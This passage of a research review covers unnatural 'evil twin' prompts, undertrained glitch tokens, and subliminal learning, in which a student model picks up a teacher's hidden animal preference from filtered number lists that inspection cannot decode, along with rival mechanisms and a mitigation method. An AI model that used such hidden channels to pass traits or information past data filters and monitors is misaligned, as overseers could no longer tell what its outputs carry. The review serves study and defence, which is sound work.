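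Melamed and colleagues repeated the search for twins after removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary that didn't appear in a collection of English text. The new twins had fewer special characters and came about as close to the original prompts. The search therefore seems to pick up odd symbols when they are available, but other tokens can work about as well.

### Which tokens do the work?

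Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined such strings in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that made it write exactly the same continuation. The main analysis covers 208 strings.

The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the strings could lose at least one token, and these strings lost 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation and bits of code made up almost half of the deleted tokens but only a quarter of those that remained. The search has to fill ten places, so some tokens are probably just filler.

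The last token was almost always necessary, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" amid gibberish and ends in "they". Pythia continues with "attack the body's own tissues", which the ordinary meanings of those words largely explain.

Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but some had so many that the average was 303. Tokens with few substitutes tended to act like keywords. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Tokens with many substitutes acted as filler. Their positions couldn't be left empty, but unrelated tokens worked equally well there.

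Some swaps changed the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the continuation referred to the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. Words in an ordinary sentence behave in roughly this way, although the tendency here was mild. Among swaps that changed a single word of the continuation, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

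The order of the tokens in these strings still matters. Shuffling every token except the last almost always stopped the model from producing the same continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that shuffling breaks up short sequences that belong together, such as the fragments of a word.

They also ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. On average, they could remove 61% of a passage's tokens without changing Pythia's continuation, and what was left often looked like a telegram. If a model needs so little of a normal passage, it's less surprising that it can continue a garbled one.

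Melamed and colleagues had considered the same explanation, that a few keywords drive the output and the rest can be ignored, but concluded that their data contradicted it. They replaced tokens in the first six positions of each prompt with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's output more for evil twins than for plain prompts, so the twins seemed to depend on nearly all of their tokens.

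The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model's preferred continuation, about eight tokens long, stayed exactly the same. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of whole answers, which can change considerably even when the preferred opening doesn't. The unknown-token marker is also unusual in a prompt, and a token it can't replace may have hundreds of other substitutes. Many of the odd tokens probably have some effect, but that doesn't give each of them a meaning.

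### A hidden vocabulary, or keywords among filler?

The idea of a hidden vocabulary became popular in 2022 because of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that was bad at writing text inside its pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used the garbled subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Daras and Dimakis also found a longer phrase that seemed to mean bugs. When they put "eating" between the bird phrase and the bug phrase, some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

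Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that the bug phrase produced bugs or pests only about half the time, and that the bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different style of picture. Finding reliable phrases took a lot of trial and error, and they don't report how many attempts failed. This is a serious omission because an image generator draws something for any prompt, so with enough attempts a few nonsense phrases will look consistent by chance.

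The philosopher Raphaël Millière's more ordinary explanation, summarised by Melamed and colleagues, is that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, and the tokenizer may cut the made-up words into pieces that also occur in the real ones. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled foreign words and found none. They guessed that the phrase's vector lies close to the vector for "bird" in the part of the system that reads prompts. Both explanations could be right, since shared word pieces can bring the vectors close together.

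Much the same seems to be true of unnatural strings in language models. A real hidden vocabulary would contain pieces whose meaning people can't recognise and that keep this meaning in new strings. The best evidence against such a vocabulary comes from Duan and colleagues. When they started the search without the original words and barred it from using them, the results were much worse, though they don't say by how much. Several of the strange-looking pieces that carry content, such as "két" and "nouvelles", are also ordinary words in some human language. In this respect "lack" is odder, because it contains no recognisable keyword for brevity.

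Models probably use the fragments and their arrangement to reconstruct a likely sentence. Treating the strings as keywords surrounded by filler doesn't explain why the order matters so much, or why the unnatural strings beat the shuffled words on maths problems. Duan and colleagues found some signs of this reconstruction inside the models. When they converted activations from intermediate layers into words, scrambled keywords had partly returned to their normal order.

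Duan and colleagues also found that a model's internal representation of a garbled text moved closer to that of the plain text as the model processed the words of a related question, so the question supplies part of the interpretation. They accept that a model might treat the same string differently in an unrelated context, so "definite meaning" is too strong. Experiments have shown only that the strings can stand in for particular sentences in particular tasks, which doesn't meet the definition of meaning.

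### Readable strings without a stable meaning

Conversely, some strings make sense to people but not to language models. A person can easily read "SolidGoldMagikarp" as three words, the last of them the name of a Pokémon, but the string became notorious for causing bizarre output in some models. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) attributes such cases to differences between two collections of text. Developers usually build the tokenizer's list of tokens from one collection before training the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection can get its own token and then hardly appear in the second. Training then rarely or never adjusts that token's embedding, so the token remains *undertrained*.

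Land and Bartolo find these tokens by looking for embeddings that are unusually small or that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%. They confirmed 67 tokens in GPT-2 XL, 556 in the smaller Llama 3 and 2,450 in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary failed the test.

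A comparison between models shows that the training text matters more than the spelling. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but learned from different text, and it had 200 confirmed tokens. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, which wasn't confirmed in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX used the same dataset for its tokenizer and model, and only ten of its tokens failed. Too much exposure to a text may also cause problems. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes some clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary in a small Qwen model to text that appeared too often in training.

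Newer models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and gives an example in which a single space changes the answer. A model described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. The paper classifies 17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% of those in Qwen3.8-27B as faulty. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because here a token also counts as faulty if the model can't spell it or count its letters, which can happen even with words the model otherwise handles well.

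Tang and colleagues propose repairing a faulty string by feeding it to the model as a different sequence of tokens that spells the same thing, without changing the model or the text. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. So the model can often process the string when it is split differently from how the tokenizer normally splits it. What a string means to a model can therefore depend on how it is divided into tokens, which the reader never sees.

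### People read meanings into nonwords too

*Pseudowords*, such as "knackets" or "spechy", follow the spelling patterns of English but aren't English words. Psychologists who use them have traditionally treated them as meaningless. In *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, de Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) asked 200 English speakers to define pseudowords, and collected ten definitions for each of 400 pseudowords.

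They used GPT-2 to turn the pseudowords and people's definitions of them into vectors, and ranked all 400 pseudowords by how close they were to each definition. The right pseudoword came first 0.55% of the time, compared with 0.25% by chance, and was among the closest twenty 7.8% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The effect is statistically clear but tiny. For real words, the right word came first 5.6% of the time.

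de Varda and colleagues conclude that people draw on regularities between the form of words and their meaning. Their method implies something about models as well. The ranking could only beat chance if GPT-2's vector for a pseudoword had something in common with what people wrote about it, so people and model must share some of these faint associations. It probably isn't just a matter of repeated fragments, because the researchers discarded definitions that shared any tokens with the pseudoword.

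Sabbatino, Troiano and colleagues (2022) found in *“splink” is happy and “phrouth” is scary* that people judge the emotion of a nonsense word partly by its surface patterns and partly by its resemblance to real words, as with "juy" and "joy". A statistical model they trained on real words predicted these judgements only weakly, with a correlation of 0.17. Miyakawa, Matsuhira and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Agree with Humans on Emotional Associations to Nonsense Words?*, describe GPT-4's agreement with people as notably strong by comparison, but exceeding a correlation of 0.17 doesn't require close agreement.

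People who know some Latin bird names might well have guessed what DALL-E 2's bird phrase meant. Duan and colleagues don't compare their models with human readers, so nobody knows how many of the maths problems a determined person could solve from the garbled text.

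## Why would a model connect a number with an animal?

Telling a chatbot that it loves the number 23 can make it prefer cats. Researchers found this while trying to explain *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires another's preference from data that seem unrelated to that preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in a July 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*.

### Owls in lists of numbers

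In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. They give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, discard replies containing anything besides numbers, and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the system prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

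The effect is most consistent in OpenAI's models and less reliable in open models. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) gives a 60% success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano. Cloud and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and Zur and colleagues count successes for seven of 18 animals in those results. Nief and colleagues mention only cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, presumably because they used a stricter standard for success. Models can also pass on preferences through computer code and written-out reasoning.

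Reading the numbers doesn't seem to reveal the animal. Cloud and colleagues had another model look for it in the data, and also put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt. Neither method identified the animal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). The student is affected only if it trains on the data.

Transfer also works mainly when the student starts as a copy of the teacher's underlying model. The signal therefore probably depends on details of the model's *weights*, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. If the lists contained a general code for owls, other models should be able to learn from it too. Cloud and colleagues showed that in small networks that classify handwritten digits, a trait can pass through meaningless outputs if teacher and student begin with the same weights.

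This case doesn't fit neatly into the categories of preexisting association, co-adapted code and concealment. The teacher isn't concealing anything. The two models don't train together, but they don't need to develop a code if they inherited the same odd connections. The student also changes during training, so its later preference isn't direct evidence of the connections it had before.

### A number in the prompt

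A closer match to "lack" is *subliminal prompting*, in which a number in the prompt changes the model's stated preference without any training. Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" was the most probable answer, but they also looked at the numbers among the improbable answers and found that "087" had become more probable.

They then reversed the procedure. When the system prompt told the model to love the number 087, "owl", which had a probability of 1% before, became one of the five most likely answers. The prompt "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Since nobody had changed the model, the association must have existed already.

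Some of these links could come from ordinary text. Hadley and Gultepe give the example of a cat-loving model that might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. A person could understand that connection once someone pointed it out, but there is no equally obvious reason for 23.

We should be careful not to generalise from 23, because a search through many numbers for the one that best promotes an animal will find an extreme case. The typical association seems to be weak. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested 18 animals with all 1,110 tokens for strings of one to three digits in Llama 3.1. For each animal, it compared how probable a number became when the model was prompted to love the animal with how probable the animal became when the model was prompted to love the number. The average correlation was 0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter model,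 which accounts for only about 1% of the variation, and 0.08 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The association between 23 and cats was found in a different model.

The prompt is also responsible for a large part of the effect. It tells the model to love something and then asks which animal it likes best, so the model has to pick one. Zur and colleagues didn't show that 23 could replace "cat" in a question about veterinary bills. If we define meaning as replaceability, 23 doesn't mean "cat", though it has a similar effect to "cat" in one kind of prompt.

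### How output vectors could link two tokens

Zur and colleagues propose *token entanglement*, the idea that raising the probability of one token also raises that of an unrelated one, because their output vectors overlap. A model has one output vector for each token. To choose the next token, it multiplies the top layer's activation $h$ with each output vector $u_i$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the token's score, and the probabilities follow from the scores:

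$$P(i) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_i}}{\sum_j e^{h \cdot u_j}}$$

Models have tens of thousands of tokens, but their activations have only thousands of dimensions, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be at right angles. If two vectors aren't at right angles, moving the activation along one of them also changes the other token's score.

An example with two dimensions shows how large the effect can be. Let the output vector for "owl" be $(1, 0)$, with $(0.6, 0.8)$ for number A and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for number B. If a system prompt about owls moves the activation by 2 in the direction of "owl", the scores change as follows:

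| Token | Output vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Owl | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 = +2 |
| Number A | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 × 0.6 = +1.2 |
| Number B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 |

The gap between the scores of A and B grows by 2.4, which multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. If the two numbers were equally likely before, the model now picks A about 11 times as often as B, although the prompt mentioned neither. The overlap works in both directions, so moving the activation by 2 towards A raises the score of "owl" by 1.2.

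According to Zur and colleagues, this entanglement could produce subliminal learning. The system prompt makes "owl" more probable in the teacher, which makes the entangled numbers more probable too, so they appear more often in the lists. When the student learns to write those numbers more often, "owl" becomes more probable in the student too.

One weak point in this argument is that the overlap could be tiny, even though having more tokens than dimensions guarantees some. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. If the cosine in the example were 0.016 rather than 0.6, the odds of A over B would rise by about 7% instead of elevenfold. Real output vectors aren't random and activations can move much further than 2, so larger effects are possible, but showing that the overlap is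 large requires measuring it.

The argument also works only if a shift carries over from one context to another. The student learns to write 087 in the middle of a list of numbers, but the effect appears when somebody asks about animals. In subliminal prompting, the number is part of the input, while the output vectors only affect the model's output. The layers in between must turn a number in the system prompt into a shift at the position of the answer, and the theory doesn't explain how.

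### Evidence for and against entanglement

If the theory is right, the entangled numbers should turn up in the training lists. Zur and colleagues checked the datasets from the original experiments and found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's dataset than in the others. They could often tell from the frequencies which animal a dataset came from. This failed for elephants, where subliminal learning had also had limited success.

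Zur and colleagues also prevented the teacher from writing any token it gave a probability below 5%. Entangled numbers are usually improbable, so this should remove many of them. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. They conclude that improbable tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. But the filter also removes improbable tokens that aren't entangled, so the success rate would also fall if those tokens carried the signal instead.

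Subliminal prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, including bears, cats and penguins, which had also transferred through training. Both methods failed for bulls, dogs and lions. Zur and colleagues take this as a sign of a common cause. It could also mean that a model's preference for some animals is easier to change by almost any method.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues challenged the entangled-token explanation more directly by removing those tokens from the training data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the preference still passed to the student. Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to a small share of the tokens, which they call *divergence tokens*. These occur where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. The effect disappeared when the researchers left these positions out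 of the student's training. So subliminal learning doesn't require entangled tokens, although they could still strengthen it.

*The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025), a blog post, also offers a weaker challenge. It attributes 78% of the reported entanglement effect to frequency bias, based on 56 animals. Such a bias is plausible, because a number that is common everywhere can easily seem specially linked to one animal. But the 78% figure shouldn't carry much weight, because the post hasn't been peer reviewed and may not test the same claim, since it credits the theory to a different group of researchers.

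### Do the output vectors predict the behaviour?

If overlapping output vectors explain subliminal prompting, the numbers whose vectors are most similar to that of "owl" should raise the probability of "owl" the most. In a September 2026 study, Velmurugan tested this for each of the 18 animals by calculating the cosine between the animal's vector and each number's vector, then correlating these cosines with the animal's probability when the system prompt told the model to love each number.

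The average correlation was 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The correlation was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals, and the average difference was too large to be explained by the choice of animals. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Velmurugan also checked how well the other 17 animals' vectors predicted each animal's results. Subtracting the average correlation for those vectors left 0.155 in the smaller model and only 0.046 in the larger one. More than half of the larger model's correlation therefore isn't specific to the animal.

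Velmurugan also tested when the number starts to control the answer. He ran a model on two prompts with different numbers and, partway through the layers, copied the activation at the last position from one run into the other. If the final animal scores shift toward those of the run the activation came from, the information that decides the answer has already reached that position by that layer. Velmurugan measured this with a coefficient that is close to 1 when the answer follows the copied activation and close to 0 when the copy makes no difference.

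| Where the copy took place | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Halfway | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Near the end | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Control came earlier in the larger model for all 18 animals. The difference in layer count (80 versus 32) doesn't fully explain this, since with eight layers left in each model, the coefficient was 0.95 in the larger one and 0.59 in the smaller one.

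The copying experiment mainly shows when the relevant information reaches the last position. It doesn't establish that the larger model determines its answer well before the output vectors are used. The theory of entanglement also requires the information to reach that position, and it doesn't specify how early. The weak and declining correlation with the output vectors is better evidence against a simple version of the theory.

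The study also tested two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits. A string like "087" has no output vector of its own in these models, so Velmurugan calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its digits. Across the 1,000 three-digit strings, the link between loving the number and loving the animal disappeared, with correlations of about −0.05 in both models.

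A different scoring method, which averaged the log probabilities over the digits and pooled numbers of one, two and three digits, gave correlations of +0.10 and +0.23. But the apparent association was between animals and the number of digits. Averaging shifts the typical score for each length, so the pooled numbers can show a positive correlation even when there is none within any length. After Velmurugan adjusted for length, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.03.

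The numbers 087 and 23 come from an older Qwen model. If that model also splits numbers into digits, it has no vector for "087", so overlap with the vector for "owl" can't explain the connection. The jump from 1% to 90% for cats would still be real, but it would need another cause.

### What the student may be learning instead

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its activations. They compared the teacher's activations with and without a system prompt about cats, and took the average difference as the teacher's vector. They removed the system prompt, added the vector, and had the model write numbers. Students trained on these numbers also acquired the preference for cats. When the researchers instead kept the system prompt and removed the vector, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

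Training moved the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing that movement removed more than half of the learned preference in the cases Blank and colleagues tested. So one vector explains a lot of the effect, but they don't claim that it explains all of it.

A vector can make a model favour cats and also disturb its choice of numbers in ways unrelated to cats. Filtering the data removes any mention of cats but leaves the disturbance in the numbers. The student gets better at predicting those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it favour cats. This would also explain why teacher and student need the same starting model. Another model represents cats along a different direction, so the same disturbance wouldn't lead it to the same preference.

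The theory predicts that an animal will fail to transfer if adding its vector doesn't change the model's preferences. Blank and colleagues added vectors for 16 animals to Qwen2.5-7B and found that the animals whose vectors changed its preferences most also tended to transfer best, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor training on the numbers affected the model's preference. They also point out that a student that loves cats never names them as its *least* favourite animal, which is hard to explain if training just makes the word "cat" more probable.

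*Subliminal learning* usually takes tens of thousands of examples, which is consistent with a faint signal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy evidence, a process in which small errors can build up over many training steps.

Hadley and Gultepe emphasise the arbitrary part of the process. They added random noise to a model's weights before copying it to make the teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, so the result suggests that accidental connections in the weights can carry the signal. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that it doesn't show these connections are the main carrier in an ordinary model.

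Their results partly contradict the steering-vector theory. When the teacher had a steering vector, the student learned one too. When the teacher had a system prompt, the student's activations showed little resemblance to the animal's vector, even though its preference had changed as much or more. The choice of vector may partly explain this. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a new vector from the prompted teacher's numbers, and this failed to transfer the preference. The two groups mostly used different models, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

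Nief and colleagues think the effect depends on the training method. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices whose rank limits how complicated a change they can make to the model. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while very low and very high ranks worked poorly. Fine-tuning the whole model removed the effect, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

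The system prompt also mattered a great deal. One student was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. It chose wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Activating the trained matrices only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently linked the preference to a word that was always present during training. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the share for wolves to as much as 76%.

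These findings make subliminal learning look fragile, but calling it an artifact may be too dismissive. Many developers use LoRA, and the most consistent results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Groups also get very different results from similar models. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe report students based on Llama 3.1 8B that chose the target animal almost every time.

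The rival theories can be partly combined. Accidental connections could determine which numbers a preference affects, divergence tokens could be where the effect is visible, and a steering vector could be what a student learns from it when the training method favours simple changes. But the theories disagree about whether a single vector is enough when the teacher has a system prompt.

### Can training block the transfer?

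A developer doesn't necessarily need to know the mechanism to prevent the transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty when the student's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The training loss at time $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

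where the first term rewards the student for predicting the teacher's answers and the second is the KL divergence from the original model. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Yanagisawa and colleagues call this *liminal training*.

In tests on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary training on number lists raised the probability of the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training cut this to 0.2. These figures are averages over the whole of training, so they aren't comparable with success rates like 60% for owls. They are also weak evidence that liminal training is useful. A list of random numbers teaches the student nothing worth keeping, so a method that stopped it from learning anything would do just as well.

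The more informative test used step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. On average, liminal training reduced the students' shift in preference from 3.3 points to 0.9. Their accuracy still improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training. But Gemma 3 4B still shifted by 4.1 points, down from 13.3, and Llama 3 8B was 7.3 points less accurate than under ordinary training.

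Applying the penalty early in training worked better than applying it late, so the student probably acquires much of the preference early. Rewording the questions often failed to stop the transfer. Freezing some of the model's layers helped only partly, and freezing more of them reduced accuracy further. We can't learn much about entanglement from these results, because the penalty limits changes in every token's probability, whatever their cause.

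### What remains of the entanglement theory

The observation behind the theory is better supported than the explanation. Telling some models to love a particular number makes them favour a particular animal, and the effect can also work in reverse, without any training. Overlapping output vectors probably contribute in models where each number has its own token. But the overlap predicts only a small part of the behaviour in the smaller Llama and less in the larger one, and it can't directly link an animal to a number that the model splits into digits.

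Entanglement explains subliminal learning even less well, since transfer still occurs without entangled tokens. Velmurugan compared several measures with published results from student models trained on data for 16 animals. Similarity between output vectors correlated with transfer at 0.56, which did not meet the study's threshold after correction for multiple tests. The effect of adding a steering vector correlated with transfer at 0.77. With only 16 animals, the difference between the two correlations could be partly luck, and 0.56 is high enough that similarity between output vectors may still play some part.

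Whether or not output vectors are involved, text can carry information for one model through connections that its ordinary meaning doesn't reveal. Some researchers suspect that false explanations of a model's activations pass on information in a similar way. The connections between numbers and animals seem to be largely specific to a particular model. The word "lack" also worked on a second model, so its effect may have a different kind of origin.

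## How can such an association be found, and told apart from chance?

The easiest way to find a word with an unexpected effect is to ask the model, which is how "lack" was found. Researchers can also let an algorithm optimise a string, as in the searches for unnatural strings, or try every word on a long list in the same sentence. All of these methods have biases. A model asked for synonyms of a new word often names words related to the one whose embedding the new word started from, so it may miss odder associations. Optimisation tailors a string to the prompts and models used in the search. Trying every word on a list can find words that nobody would have thought of, but if the list is long, some will look effective by chance.

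A search only produces candidates. The next step is to test each one on prompts that the search didn't use, and to measure side effects as well as the intended effect. Hewitt and colleagues did this for five of their more complex concepts with AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a word that produces the concept but ruins the answer doesn't score well. The new word for mentioning islands averaged 2.00 for the concept and 1.89 for following instructions. The word for mentioning payments also averaged 2.00 for the concept, but only 1.56 for following instructions. Its answers seem to have strayed further from the question, which the concept score alone would have hidden.

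For "lack", the intended effect is a shorter answer. A careful test would also check whether the answers are still correct, complete and grammatical.

### Comparison words

A drop in length means little until we know what other words do in the same place. Each comparison guards against a different mistake.

| Request added to the prompt | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| "Give me an answer" | Crediting the word with an effect of the extra sentence |
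| "Give me a short answer" | Blaming the word when the test can't detect brevity |
| "Give me a river answer", and the same with many other common nouns | Crediting the word with an effect that most nouns have there |
| "Give me a spechy answer", and the same with other nonwords | Mistaking a reaction to unfamiliar text for an association |

The random words should be about as common as the candidate, because models can react strangely to tokens they rarely saw in training. They should also be the same part of speech, because bad grammar might have an effect of its own. "Give me a lack answer", for example, has a noun where we would expect an adjective. Longer strings should also be matched for length. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models notice changes to their own activations, compared a document about introspection with filler text and an upbeat text about gardening,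 both with about as many tokens as the document.

One or two random words aren't enough for comparison. With the seven synonyms that Gemma gave for its single-sentence word, its answers averaged anywhere from 7.0 to 42.8 sentences depending on the synonym, so a single control word could make "lack" look either remarkable or ordinary. If "lack" beat 99 random nouns, it would probably be among the top few per cent. Showing that such words are one in a thousand would require a much larger sample.

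Testing the word in other sentences shows whether the effect comes from the word itself or only from its combination with one sentence. Repeating the test on other models, preferably from different developers, shows whether the effect is limited to one model or closely related models.

### The luck of the best word

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher scans 1,000 words, none of which has any real effect. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance typically moves it about that far from the truth. About 95% of the scores will be within 10 points of zero, but the researcher will be most interested in the highest one.

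*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for how high that score will be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of $n$ scores is on average about

$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

standard errors above zero. For 1,000 words, this comes to 3.24 standard errors, or about 16 points.

| Words without any effect | Average score of the best one |
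|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |
| 10,000 | 19.3 points |

A score of 16 would be strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance, because a word with no effect would reach it only about once in 1,700 tests. But if we test 1,000 words, we should expect the best score to be about 16 even if none of them has an effect. The formula assumes independent errors. If every word is tested on the same questions, the errors will be partly correlated and the best score will usually be somewhat lower.

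Retesting the winner on new prompts removes this bias. A word that won by luck will score zero on average on the new prompts. The standard error is still 5 points, so a score above about 10 would be reasonable evidence of an effect. If the researcher retests the best 20 words instead of one, the threshold should rise to about 14 points to keep the chance of any false discovery near 5%. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and lower that threshold to 7.

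Hewitt and colleagues' results have a mild version of this problem. The 39% average for the best synonyms comes from the same questions used to choose them. The 25% average for the synonyms Gemma suggested most often doesn't have this bias, because their scores weren't used to choose them.

Testing on new prompts can show that a word has a real effect, but in practice nearly every word has some effect. Suppose the true effects of the 1,000 words vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best word would then score about 36 points in the scan and about 29 on new prompts. Its effect would be real, but it might just be an extreme case of the ordinary variation between words. Whether it counts as a second meaning depends on what else the word does.

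The same bias arises when someone tries several phrasings or several measures and reports only the one that worked. Choosing the phrasing and the measure before the final test helps prevent this.

### Looking inside the model

Measuring a model's answers shows that a word has an effect but not how the word produces it. Some methods try to read the model's internal numbers, starting with the word's embedding.

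An embedding's *nearest neighbours* are the tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar directions. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) looked at the neighbours of *soft prompts*, which, much like neologisms, are trained embeddings that make a frozen model do a task. The five nearest neighbours of a trained embedding tended to be closely related words, which wasn't true of random vectors. For a set of questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, the neighbours often included words like "science" and "technology". But if an embedding had started as a particular word's embedding, that word often remained among its neighbours, as "accurate" and "single" seem to have done in Gemma's synonyms.

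The tokens nearest the trained embedding may also fail to do what it does. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes them as gibberish that loses all of the soft prompt's benefit when substituted for it, but *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that the same swap kept most of the benefit in a model that handles images and text. Some tokens are also close to many unrelated tokens, which *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) treats as a nuisance when comparing vocabulary items. Neighbours are therefore best used as additional candidates for substitution.

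We may not learn much about an existing word from the words with the closest embeddings. For "lack", these could be "absence" and "deficiency", with the link to brevity appearing only in later layers.

#### The logit lens

The *logit lens* reads those later layers. It multiplies the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with the output vectors, as the model itself does only at the top layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

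where $W_U$ is the table of output vectors. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

The method can produce results that are easy to interpret. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used it on a steering vector that makes reasoning models detect more errors. The highest-ranked tokens included "Nope", "Wait" and Chinese expressions for "but actually". If "lack" affected a model through the idea of brevity, including it in a request might similarly raise "brief" or "short" in the ranking.

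But the logit lens can miss what drives a model's behaviour. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models on 12 tasks, such as naming opposites and capitals. For each task, Nadaf took the average difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples, and added this vector to the activations in new prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector got the model to do the task, but the lens could not find the right answers at any layer. In only three combinations, the lens found the right answers but the vector did not get the model to do the task. Some vectors with success rates above 90% decoded to incoherent sets of tokens.

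The threshold for success was only 10% accuracy for both the vector and the lens. The lens was also applied to runs without the vector, when the model may not have been in the process of producing the answers. But adding the vector to Llama and Gemma models barely changed the lens's readings on these tasks, even though the models now did them. A more flexible decoder recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

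So "lack" could still work through something like brevity even if "brief" didn't appear under the lens, and seeing "brief" there wouldn't show that it shortens the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the lens is correlational and doesn't test what role a token plays. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first halfway through the model.

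#### Asking about an inserted activation

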